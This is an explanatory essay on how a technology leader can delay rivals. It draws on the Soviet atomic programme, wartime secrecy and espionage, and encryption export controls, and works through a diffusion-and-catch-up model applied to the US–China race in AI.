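# Buying time in a technology race: how a leader can delay rivals, and why the delay usually ends

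## Delay, prevention and lead: the terms of the question

A technology race is a contest in which two or more states or companies try to develop the same technology. The leader can put more effort into its own programme, and it can also try to slow the others, for instance by keeping results secret, refusing to sell them materials, or sabotaging their plants. The United States tried to slow its rivals with the atomic bomb in the 1940s and is doing so today with the chips that run artificial intelligence. Such measures delay rivals but seldom remove their ability to do the work themselves. Most of the argument about them concerns how long the delay lasts and whether the extra time justifies the measures.

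The standard historical case is the American atomic monopoly, the period in which only the United States had the bomb.

- 16 July 1945: American scientists explode the first atomic device, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. In August American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 20 August 1945: Stalin sets up a Special Committee under his secret-police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to find uranium, build an atomic industry and organise espionage abroad. The text is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945).
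- 21 June 1946: The Soviet government sets 1 January 1948 as the date for the first bomb to go to tests, in the same archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946).
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, about 20 months behind that schedule.
- 23 September 1949: President Truman announces the Soviet test, which the US Air Force had detected from radioactive debris in the air.

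The monopoly had lasted four years and six weeks. Did the Americans do anything that prolonged it, and could anything have made it permanent?

The answer to the first question is probably yes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime programme that built the American bomb, had secretly cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. Espionage, which the Americans failed to prevent, sped it up. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test and draws on the historian David Holloway, estimates that stolen secrets shortened the project by a year or two. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports a less precise estimate from Holloway of "months or even years". The net effect of the uranium shortage and the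 espionage on the four years is therefore uncertain.

The missed deadline alone does not show that the Americans delayed the Soviet bomb, because a plan can also slip if it was never realistic. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov remark in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the phases of the 1946 plan were extremely short. The delay is only the part of the four years that the Soviet Union would not have needed had the Americans left it alone. If Soviet engineers with plenty of uranium would have tested a bomb in August 1948, then cornering the uranium supply delayed the bomb by one year.

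Probably only war could have prevented a Soviet bomb permanently. Uranium proved reasonably plentiful once governments looked for it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study of Russian publications on the project, emphasises that Soviet physicists had done outstanding nuclear research before the German invasion. The heads of the Soviet programme decided in 1946 to copy the American designs as closely as they could, but Goncharov and colleagues insist that the stolen material was no substitute for the programme's own work, since its scientists ran a full cycle of experiments, calculations and design studies before the test. People able to check a bomb design that thoroughly could very probably have produced one themselves, only later.

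### Leaders, followers and delaying tactics

The leader is the party that is ahead in developing a technology, and a follower is a rival that is behind and still trying. A follower can make progress in two ways. Own research is progress made without learning or taking anything from the leader. Diffusion is progress made by learning from the leader, copying it or stealing from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) bases a mathematical model of an AI race on this difference. Independent development means reaching a capability through own research, whether or not somebody else already has it. The Soviet Union built its bomb through a mixture of own research and diffusion. It copied the design but had to provide the physics, mines, reactors and factories itself.

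A delaying tactic is an action that makes a rival arrive later but leaves it able to arrive. There are four families of them:

- Secrecy keeps the follower from learning what the leader knows.
- Withholding inputs deprives the follower of materials, machines, components or skilled people, often by means of an export control, which is a legal ban or licence requirement on selling or sending a technology abroad.
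- Sabotage damages the follower's equipment, facilities or work.
- Control of release means deciding when, and to whom, to give or sell a finished technology, since a follower can study any copy it gets hold of.

Groves's uranium purchases belong to the second family, as do the limits on China's access to advanced chips that Washington introduced in October 2022. The Biden administration saw those limits as a way to slow Chinese AI, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

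### Three aims that people confuse

A leader may want to prevent a rival from ever having a capability, to delay the rival in getting it, or to stay ahead of the rival. Commentators often confuse these goals and then judge a policy against one its makers didn't have. Goswami writes in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that governments withhold technology for goals ranging from outright long-term denial to a short delay that brings a country to the bargaining table, and that their success has to be judged against whichever goal they had.

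After 1945, the United States failed to prevent a Soviet bomb, but its hold on uranium delayed one, and it kept its lead after its monopoly ended. The Soviet Union did not carry out a second test for more than two years, according to a web history also called *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953.

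When prevention failed depends on what "having the bomb" means. Gordin lists several meanings that American forecasters of the 1940s rarely distinguished: knowing how to make a bomb, running a reactor, carrying out a first test, holding a sizable stockpile, and being able to hit the American heartland. The American monopoly ended in August 1949 if the measure is the first Soviet test, but lasted some years longer if it is a stockpile. A claim that a leader has "lost" a technology to a rival should likewise specify which milestone the rival has reached.

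Delaying a rival and keeping a lead are also separate aims. A leader can stay ahead without delaying anybody, by moving faster. It can impose a long delay and still lose its lead if it stops working while the follower carries on.

American export policy has mostly aimed at staying ahead. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), its core logic since 1949 has been to keep a qualitative military edge. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* recalls the Commerce Department's talk of keeping China "two generations behind" in chips, which also describes a lead rather than prevention because it specifies a gap to maintain. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) apply the stricter test of prevention to CoCom, the body through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. One lesson they draw is that CoCom did not prevent the Soviet Union from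 getting key technologies. That is strong evidence that CoCom failed at prevention, but it leaves open whether the technologies arrived late enough to matter. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, distinguishes delay from lead in today's chip controls. He argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, which also takes sustained investment in innovation at home.

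### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The question "How far behind is the follower?" has at least three answers. Suppose two companies make batteries, and a single score measures battery quality. The leader's battery scores 100, the follower's scores 70, and both scores rise by 5 points a month.

The capability gap is how much more the leader's technology can do than the follower's at a given date. Here it is 30 points. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Here it is six months, because the leader scored 70 six months ago. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving today.

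Catch-up time can be longer than the six-month calendar lag. The follower closes the 30-point gap in six months only if it can keep gaining 5 points a month without a moving leader to learn from. Suppose that 4 of those 5 points come from diffusion and 1 from its own research, and that the diffusion part shrinks in proportion to the gap, because less remains to copy. Six months after the leader stops, the follower is still about 9 points behind. It draws level after about 12 months, twice the calendar lag.

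Gan uses almost the same proportions for AI. In his main scenario, the follower is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The six-month lag is a gap of only about 0.06 on his capability scale, which runs from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the diffusion share follows from them, so none of the three was measured in a real country.

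The gap and the lag can also change separately. If both battery companies speed up to 10 points a month and the follower stays six months behind, the gap doubles to 60 points. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to a cycling race in which the leader reaches a downhill stretch and a thirty-second lead covers more and more road. Knowing that one country is "six months behind" another in AI is therefore little help in judging how different their systems are, and even less help in judging how long the leader could safely pause.

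### The argument over AI

Readers need a few technical terms to follow today's version of the dispute. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data or score well on a task. Compute is the computing power this takes. Gan describes it as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses, and points out that research and customers compete for it, because a chip that is answering users' questions is not available for training the next model.

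An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published them, it has no practical way to recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets users send questions to the model over the internet. A rival can still learn from the answers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic called for tighter export controls on the grounds that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

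Critics say the controls slow a rival without stopping it, and push it to make for itself what it used to buy. The finance scholar Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, argues that the controls cost American firms revenue that other customers do not replace, that front companies and smugglers evade them, and that they may drive China to cut its dependence on American technology faster. He gives the example of the Chinese company Huawei, which almost collapsed after the first controls in 2019 but surprised the markets in 2023 with a phone containing advanced chips. Goswami goes further and expects that denial can leave the target stronger in the long run, because the target builds its own innovation system. Macchiavelli acknowledges that there is little or no empirical evidence on how large the effect is.

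Defenders say the right comparison is with how fast China would have advanced without the controls. In their reply to Macchiavelli, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman point out that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the current controls, and they think China would have advanced faster without them. Chinese developers, they write, have been paying twice the market price for smuggled chips, and the country's own chip production still trails the leading edge despite heavy subsidies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, similarly argues that well-designed controls raise China's costs, lengthen its timelines and give the United States time (FDD 2025). Girishankar and Borman add that the extra time has value only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

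They are right about the comparison. But although China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, the controls may have made it want one much more. Smuggling at double the price shows that the controls raise costs, but not how many months of delay they produce.

This reflects a disagreement about whether a lead in AI can last. RAND, the American research organisation, sets out two views of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. On the first view, rivals invest and imitate as they did with earlier technologies, so early advantages erode, and only how fast they erode is uncertain. On the second, AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that would let a leader make its advantage permanent. People most often have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Rhodium Group's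 *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes this mechanism as central to the current debate over American controls.

Even on the first view, a temporary delay can matter. Burr connects the end of the atomic monopoly with Stalin's greater confidence in backing North Korea's plan to invade the South, and with an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. If the Soviet test had come two years later, those decisions might have been different, though nobody can show that they would have been. On the second view, a delay's value depends almost entirely on when it falls. A year's delay could decide who ends up ahead if it covers the period when AI begins to speed up its own development, but it may be worth very little if it ends before then.

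## How long a follower takes to catch up

How much time a delaying tactic gains depends on how the follower makes progress. Cutting a follower off from the leader can delay it by years if it mostly copies, but changes little if it does most of its own research. Gan's model of an AI race expresses this relationship in arithmetic that works for any technology, including that of the two battery companies, whose scores of 100 and 70 both rise by 5 points a month.

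### Two sources of progress

Gan assumes that the follower's own research adds a fixed amount each month, which he calls a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. He writes the share as δ (the Greek letter delta) and the gap as G, so that

follower's speed = a + δG

If a is 1.02 points a month and δ is 0.133 for the battery companies, diffusion contributes 3.98 points a month at a gap of 30 points. Adding a gives the follower's total of 5 points a month.

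The diffusion term is much older than the AI debate. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) assumed that the technology a country uses improves in proportion to its distance from the best technology known, and that better-educated managers close the distance faster. Their equation has no separate term for the country's own research.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less is left to copy and what is left may be harder to copy. A battery maker that is 30 points behind can buy the leader's cell, cut it open and find improvements that anyone in the trade would recognise. By the time it is 3 points behind, it has already used those improvements, and the remaining gap may come from production steps that can't be seen in a finished cell. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) builds a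 similar pattern into a model of economic growth, in which copying is cheaper than innovation over some range, but its cost tends to rise, which slows the followers down.

### The catch-up time after a halt

Suppose the leader stops at 100. The gap now shrinks at the follower's speed, a + δG, which itself falls as the gap shrinks.

| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Own research (points a month) | Diffusion (points a month) |
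|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Over the year, the follower gains about 18 of the 30 points from diffusion and about 12 from its own research, although diffusion is four times as fast at the start.

A formula for the catch-up time follows in a few lines. Add the constant a/δ to the gap, and call the sum H. Since a + δG equals δ(G + a/δ), the sum H falls at the rate δH. It therefore shrinks by the same proportion every month, as a radioactive substance does, and after t months it has fallen to e^(−δt) of its starting value. The follower draws level when G is zero, which is when H has fallen to a/δ. Write u for δG/a at the moment of the halt, that is, for the ratio of diffusion to own research. H then has to fall by a factor of 1 + u, and the time this takes is

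T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the battery example H starts at 37.65 points and has to fall to 7.65, a factor of 4.92. At a rate of 13.3 percent a month that takes 12 months.

The calendar lag is simpler. Before the halt the follower was keeping pace at a speed of a + δG, so it was G/(a + δG) months behind, here 30/5 or six. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

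T/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

The expression now depends only on u. If the follower copies almost nothing, u is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, so a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up. The ratio grows without limit as copying becomes more important.

Gan uses the expression backwards. He has a lag and a catch-up time and wants to know how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. A lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 make the ratio 2. Trying values of u gives 1.85 for u = 3 and 2.15 for u = 5, and the ratio reaches 2 at about 3.92. It follows that δ is ln(4.92)/12, or 0.133 a month, and that diffusion supplies u/(1 + u), or 80 percent, of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. (The 81 percent in Gan's main scenario comes from a version of the model in which speeds change over time.)

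### What cutting diffusion gains, and its upper limit

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by making copying harder. Gan shows that cutting the follower's own research by a small percentage adds that percentage of the calendar lag to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the difference is also six months, so a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

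Larger cuts gain more time, but halving just one source of progress adds less than five months. If the leader halves δ, u also halves, to 1.96, and the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 16.3. Halving the follower's own research has almost the same effect, raising it to 16.4 months. Halving both raises it to 24 months, because everything the follower does then takes twice as long. Together the two cuts gain 12 months, while their separate gains add up to fewer than nine, because when only one source of progress is cut, the other partly makes up for the loss.

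What if the leader could stop diffusion altogether? The follower would then have to cover the whole gap by its own research, and would need G/a months. In the battery example this is 30 points at 1.02 points a month, or about 29.5 months. No degree of secrecy can push the catch-up time beyond that figure as long as the gap and the follower's own research stay as they are. **While a is above zero, blocking diffusion can lengthen the catch-up time but cannot make it infinite.**

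The longest a follower can take to catch up is its calendar lag divided by the share of its progress that comes from its own research. A follower that is six months behind and gets a fifth of its progress from its own research needs at most 30 months.

A follower catches up sooner if its research speeds up over time. In Gan's full model, the follower's research capacity doubles every year as its stock of computing power grows, and better AI models also make its research more productive.

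| Change | Catch-up time at constant speeds (months) | Catch-up time in the full model (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Own research cut by a quarter | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Diffusion ended | 29.5 | about 20 |

Halving diffusion gains the leader 2.9 months in the full model, compared with 4.3 months at constant speeds. The gain is smaller in the full model because the follower's own research has become faster since the halt by the time the follower has to rely on it. The last figure in the right-hand column comes from applying Gan's formula for a rival that learns nothing from the leader to the follower in his main scenario. Growth in the follower's own capacity makes that figure more than nine months shorter than the constant-speed limit.

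### When own research is zero

The formula makes the catch-up time infinite when a is zero, but this can describe two very different situations.

A follower that does no research may still be able to copy the leader. Nelson and Phelps wrote about this case and found that the gap approaches zero when the frontier stops moving. With a δ of 0.133, the gap halves about every five months. The battery follower is within one point of the leader after 26 months. It never quite draws level, but no customer would notice the difference, so the leader has only delayed it.

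The follower may instead lack something essential, such as uranium for a bomb. Then copying stops as well, because even perfect drawings don't produce a weapon without the material. Both terms are zero, so the gap stays the same. The delay then depends on how long the shortage lasts. If the battery follower can't get lithium for two years and can do nothing useful meanwhile, it needs 24 months plus the original 12. If it spends the two years designing a factory, it needs less time.

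Cutting a follower's own research, short of eliminating it, can cause a delay with no upper limit, unlike cutting diffusion, but the delay is small for the size of the cut. A follower that loses 90 percent of its own research and keeps copying freely catches up in about 28 months, and one that loses 99 percent takes 45. To gain three years, a leader would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's research capacity and keep it destroyed.

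### When the leader keeps moving

Leaders rarely stop. Let the leader advance at a steady speed v. The gap grows by v each month and shrinks by a + δG, and it settles where the two are equal, at

G = (v − a)/δ

For the battery companies this is (5 − 1.02)/0.133, or 30 points, which is the gap they started with, so it stays the same. The follower would gain ground if the gap were wider, because it would have more to copy, and lose ground if the gap were narrower.

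The leader can therefore stay ahead for good, even though the follower reaches every level six months after the leader does. That is good enough for a company that wants to sell the best battery. It helps a government much less if the government fears what a rival could do with a weapon of a given power, because the rival will have that weapon six months after the government does, whether or not the government has a better one by then.

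Halving diffusion eventually doubles the gap to 60 points and the lag to 12 months. A year after the change, the follower is about nine months behind, and after two years about 11. The follower reaches a score of 100 only 2.6 months later than it otherwise would. The full six months of extra delay apply only to levels that the leader reaches some years from now, so the leader has to start using a tactic against copying well before it reaches the capability it most wants to withhold.

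Halving the follower's own research gains the leader as much time as halving diffusion if the leader has halted, but less if the leader keeps advancing. When the leader advances at 5 points a month, halving the follower's research widens the settled lag from six months to only 6.8, and ending it widens the lag to 7.5. The effect is small because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy, and copying makes up most of the loss. On these assumptions, a leader that intends to keep advancing should care far more about preventing leaks than about limiting its rival's research.

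Anthropic argued in 2026 that if the United States and its allies act against export-control evasion and distillation, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. On the numbers above, starting from a six-month lag, they would have to halve diffusion for the lead to settle at 12 months, and cut it by three quarters for the lead to settle at 24. But two years after a three-quarters cut, the lead would still be only about 16 months. To reach 24 months by then, they would have to stop diffusion almost entirely. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible on these numbers, but the upper end is very ambitious.

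A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its place if v is greater than a, because the settled gap is then positive and the follower never overtakes. A battery leader that drops from 5 points a month to 2 stays ahead, with a settled gap of about 7 points. But if the leader then halted, the follower could close that gap in five months, compared with 12 before the slowdown. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes. If the same leader dropped to half a point a month, it would lose its place after about 16 months.

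A leader can stay ahead at a very low speed when the follower depends heavily on copying. In the battery example, that speed is a fifth of the leader's normal pace. In Gan's full model, the leader normally uses half of its compute to make its systems more capable, but 0.86 percent would be enough to stay ahead. The figure is this low because of two assumptions: the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, and a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its research speed. A leader running at the minimum speed would have almost no margin for error, which matters for any government considering a pause.

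### How far the numbers can be trusted

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. These judgments underlie Gan's figures of six and 12 months. Catching up would take longer than the current lead, according to the paper, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

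There is some data on the lag. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. How long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped has not been measured, because no leading country has done so.

Measurements of the lag and the gap cannot show how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been, on average, four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points behind on its index of capability, a difference similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two averages suggest that the frontier has moved at about 2 points a month. A follower that stays 8 points behind must also gain about 2 points a month, but the averages would be the same whether those gains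 came from its own research, from copying, or from any mix of the two.

The uncertainty greatly affects the upper limit. The next table holds the catch-up time at 12 months, varies the lag across the AI Futures Project's range, and uses constant speeds.

| Calendar lag (months) | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time if diffusion halves (months) | Catch-up time if diffusion ends (months) |
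|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 18.6 | 67 |
| 6 | 80% | 16.3 | 29.5 |
| 8 | 58% | 14.5 | 19 |

The effect of halving diffusion is fairly stable, adding between two and a half and six and a half months to the lag. The limit, which is the lag under perfect secrecy, varies by a factor of more than three. A claim that perfect secrecy would keep China behind for five years, or for only a year and a half, is in effect a claim about how much Chinese laboratories could do alone.

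There is reason to think Chinese companies could do a good deal of research of their own. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that distillation clearly helps them but that several other factors matter at least as much, and that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". Some of those factors, such as cyber intrusions and insiders, are also forms of diffusion, so stopping distillation would leave many other ways to copy. Gan's scenario assumes that the follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If the innovation Toner describes is substantial, that assumption is too low for China, and the scenario's catch-up time of 12 months is too long. Keeping the lag at six months, Gan calculates that the catch-up time falls to 9.1 months if diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress, and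 to 7.6 months if it supplies 41 percent.

The form of the diffusion term is an assumption as well. The follower in Gan's model learns fastest when it is furthest behind, which cannot be true at every distance, since a country without electrical engineers gains little from a stolen chip design. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compare this form with a logistic one, in which copying is slow for followers that are either very close or very far behind. The logistic form fit productivity data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 better, though less clearly in some versions of the test. They estimate that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of these did fall further behind over the next 35 years.

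National productivity is very different from a race between advanced laboratories, and China is not short of engineers. Still, under the logistic form, the gap behind a moving leader need not stabilize. If the leader pushes a weak follower far enough back, the follower also becomes less able to copy and may fall behind permanently. The delay is still limited once the leader halts. A follower whose own research advances at a steady rate a closes a fixed gap G in at most G/a months, whatever form diffusion takes, because diffusion can only speed it up.

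The model also treats a follower's own research and its copying as separate, which they probably aren't. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argues that firms do research partly to learn from their competitors. A company that has never built a battery will not understand much of what it finds in a rival's battery. A shortage of machines or chips that slows a follower's experiments may therefore slow its copying too, and delay it longer than the calculation for its own research alone suggests. The effect of secrecy is harder to predict. Cohen and Levinthal show that the chance to learn from others can encourage research, so a follower with nothing to learn from might do less of it. It might also do more, because a rival denied a technology often puts extra effort into developing its own.

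Followers also choose how hard to try to catch up. In *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation*, Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2012) model producers who can invest in either innovation or imitation, and find that the imitators choose to settle below the frontier. Such a follower might not catch up even if it could, so a lasting lead is weak evidence that the leader's tactics worked.

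Finally, Gan's follower has only one party to copy from. Real followers can also learn from each other, or from a third country that the leader supplies freely. If a second battery company is 10 points behind the leader and publishes its designs, the follower at 70 can reach 90 by copying them, however well the leader guards its factory. The follower then has to cover only 10 points through its own research instead of 30, and the upper limit on the delay falls accordingly.

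## Keeping knowledge secret

A leader that keeps its work secret is trying to reduce diffusion. How well this works depends on what the leader is hiding. A new technology usually involves four kinds of knowledge:

- That the technology works at all. A follower that knows this can commit money without fearing that the effort is hopeless.
- Which route works. Early research explores many approaches, and a follower that knows the right one can skip the others.
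- The design, in the form of drawings, measurements, recipes or computer code.
- The skill of making it. Much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not carry.

The fact that a technology is possible usually leaks first, then the design, and finally the skill to build it, because the first takes one sentence to pass on and the last takes experienced people. The world learned that an atomic bomb was possible when one exploded over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Soviet intelligence had a very detailed design by that October. The first Soviet test came 46 months later, because the Soviets also needed mines, reactors and factories, and people who had learned to run them.

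A public demonstration immediately reveals that a technology works, and that knowledge can be very valuable to rivals. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that an explosion would need 44 tons of uranium. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put the figure at a pound or two of the rare isotope uranium-235. With estimates so far apart, no government could tell whether a bomb was affordable. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares the decision to an auction in which losing bidders also have to pay, because a government that spends too little loses the money and gets no weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima removed most of that risk, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

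Secrecy can itself be a clue. During the Second World War, Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb.

### The physicists' silence, 1939 to 1941

In 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus set off reactions in others. He transferred his patent application to the British navy to keep it secret. The secret held for five years, mainly because hardly anyone else was looking for such a reaction.

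In January 1939, physicists everywhere learned that uranium nuclei could split. Szilard wanted to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard persuaded Fermi to delay publishing, but Joliot-Curie decided to go ahead, and his team's papers appeared in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The second showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The Americans then published the similar results they had been holding back. On 29 April German officials and scientists met in secret to discuss fission, and the war office set up a secret project straight afterwards.

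This kind of voluntary silence fails if one capable group refuses to join, and every group has a reason to refuse. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie both wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he thought science had to stay open to rise above national disputes.

Silence was easier to maintain once Europe was at war. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on uranium before printing them. Szilard got Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite and Louis Turner to withhold a paper on the idea of a plutonium bomb.

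The graphite measurements are the best-known case in which this silence may have mattered. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Graphite and heavy water both work. German physicists tested graphite, perhaps with impure samples, and wrongly concluded that it would not work. They therefore depended on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway. British physicists made the same mistake, but the Americans later told them about it. Nobody told the Germans, and Ord writes that they never found out.

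Fermi's silence may not have been the reason the Germans rejected graphite. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. According to the historian Mark Walker, however, German army officials did learn from the physicist Wilhelm Hanle that purer graphite might work, but thought it too expensive while they could get heavy water from Norway.

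A paper by Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, would have been harder to overlook than the Soviet one. But the German programme also used an inefficient reactor layout until February 1945 and never received anything close to American funding. Open publication might have given Germany a working reactor sooner, but very probably not a bomb before it surrendered in May 1945.

### What Soviet spies passed on

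The Soviet programme got past American and British secrecy by spying on a very large scale. In 1944 its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, noted that the latest batch of documents alone came to about 3,000 pages. One Soviet estimate puts the total at 10,000 pages.

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow had it about as early as the scientists in the American programme did. In March 1943 Soviet spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium that could fuel a bomb. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had supplied a detailed account of the implosion bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

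The reports of March 1943 show that a capable follower may need very little information. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator form a uniform mixture, and had correctly calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. Then they learned one fact from spies, that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. This led them to look at other arrangements, and they almost immediately found for themselves one that works, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator.

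Publishing a result helps a follower only if the follower knows what it is for. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other scientists protested that the paper gave too much away. The same physicists missed the clue, and the Soviet programme made no use of the paper for three years, until its spies reported that plutonium mattered.

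According to Ord, historians often say the espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years, and Burr gives the same range. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on the programme having learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Those dates are 29 months apart, but the programme could not have used all of that time, because in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. The plutonium reports alone therefore probably saved less than two years, though the implosion documents saved further time after the war.

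### The Smyth Report

Rhodes's comparison uses August 1945 as its later date because the United States itself published the plutonium route that month. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the project. It covered isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion and some other technical details.

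General Groves had commissioned the report to protect the remaining secrets. Thousands of scientists were about to return to universities and companies, and he could not expect all of them to say nothing about the past few years. The report set out what they could discuss, and anyone who went further risked prosecution.

The Smyth Report would have greatly helped a country starting from nothing, but the Soviet programme already knew most of what it contained and used it chiefly to check its spies' sometimes unreliable reports. One of its most useful disclosures was accidental. The first version had a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret, so they removed the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion and realised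 that the problem was important.

### Encryption software

A spy could carry drawings of the bomb out of Los Alamos, but a rival still needed a plutonium factory to build one. Software has no such physical barrier. With its controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, the American government tried to restrict something that anyone could copy almost for free.

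For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market products only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

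Strong encryption had left the United States long before the Commerce Department lifted most of its export limits on retail encryption products in January 2000. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but dropped the case without charges. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so in 1997 PGP's makers printed the source code of a new version and shipped the volumes to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

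The controls did have an effect, but mostly on people who were not trying to get around them. The international versions of popular web browsers came with weak encryption, and most users kept whatever their browser gave them. A foreign government or bank that wanted strong encryption could get it within days. **When copying is nearly free, a control can slow the spread of a technology among casual users for years and hardly delay a determined rival at all.**

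### Three ways to take an AI model's abilities

A trained AI model is also software. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes and fits on a single disk drive. A rival can get at the knowledge inside a model in three ways, and each transfers something different.

Stolen weights give the follower the leader's current model, which it can run on any sufficiently large set of chips, but not the knowledge of how to build the next one. In the battery example, the follower would jump immediately from 70 points to 100. If the leader kept advancing and nothing else changed, the follower would be about 16 points behind again after six months and 24 after a year. But if the leader had halted, the theft would end its lead permanently. A follower in AI is also less certain to fall behind again than one in batteries, because it can use the stolen model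 to speed up its own research.

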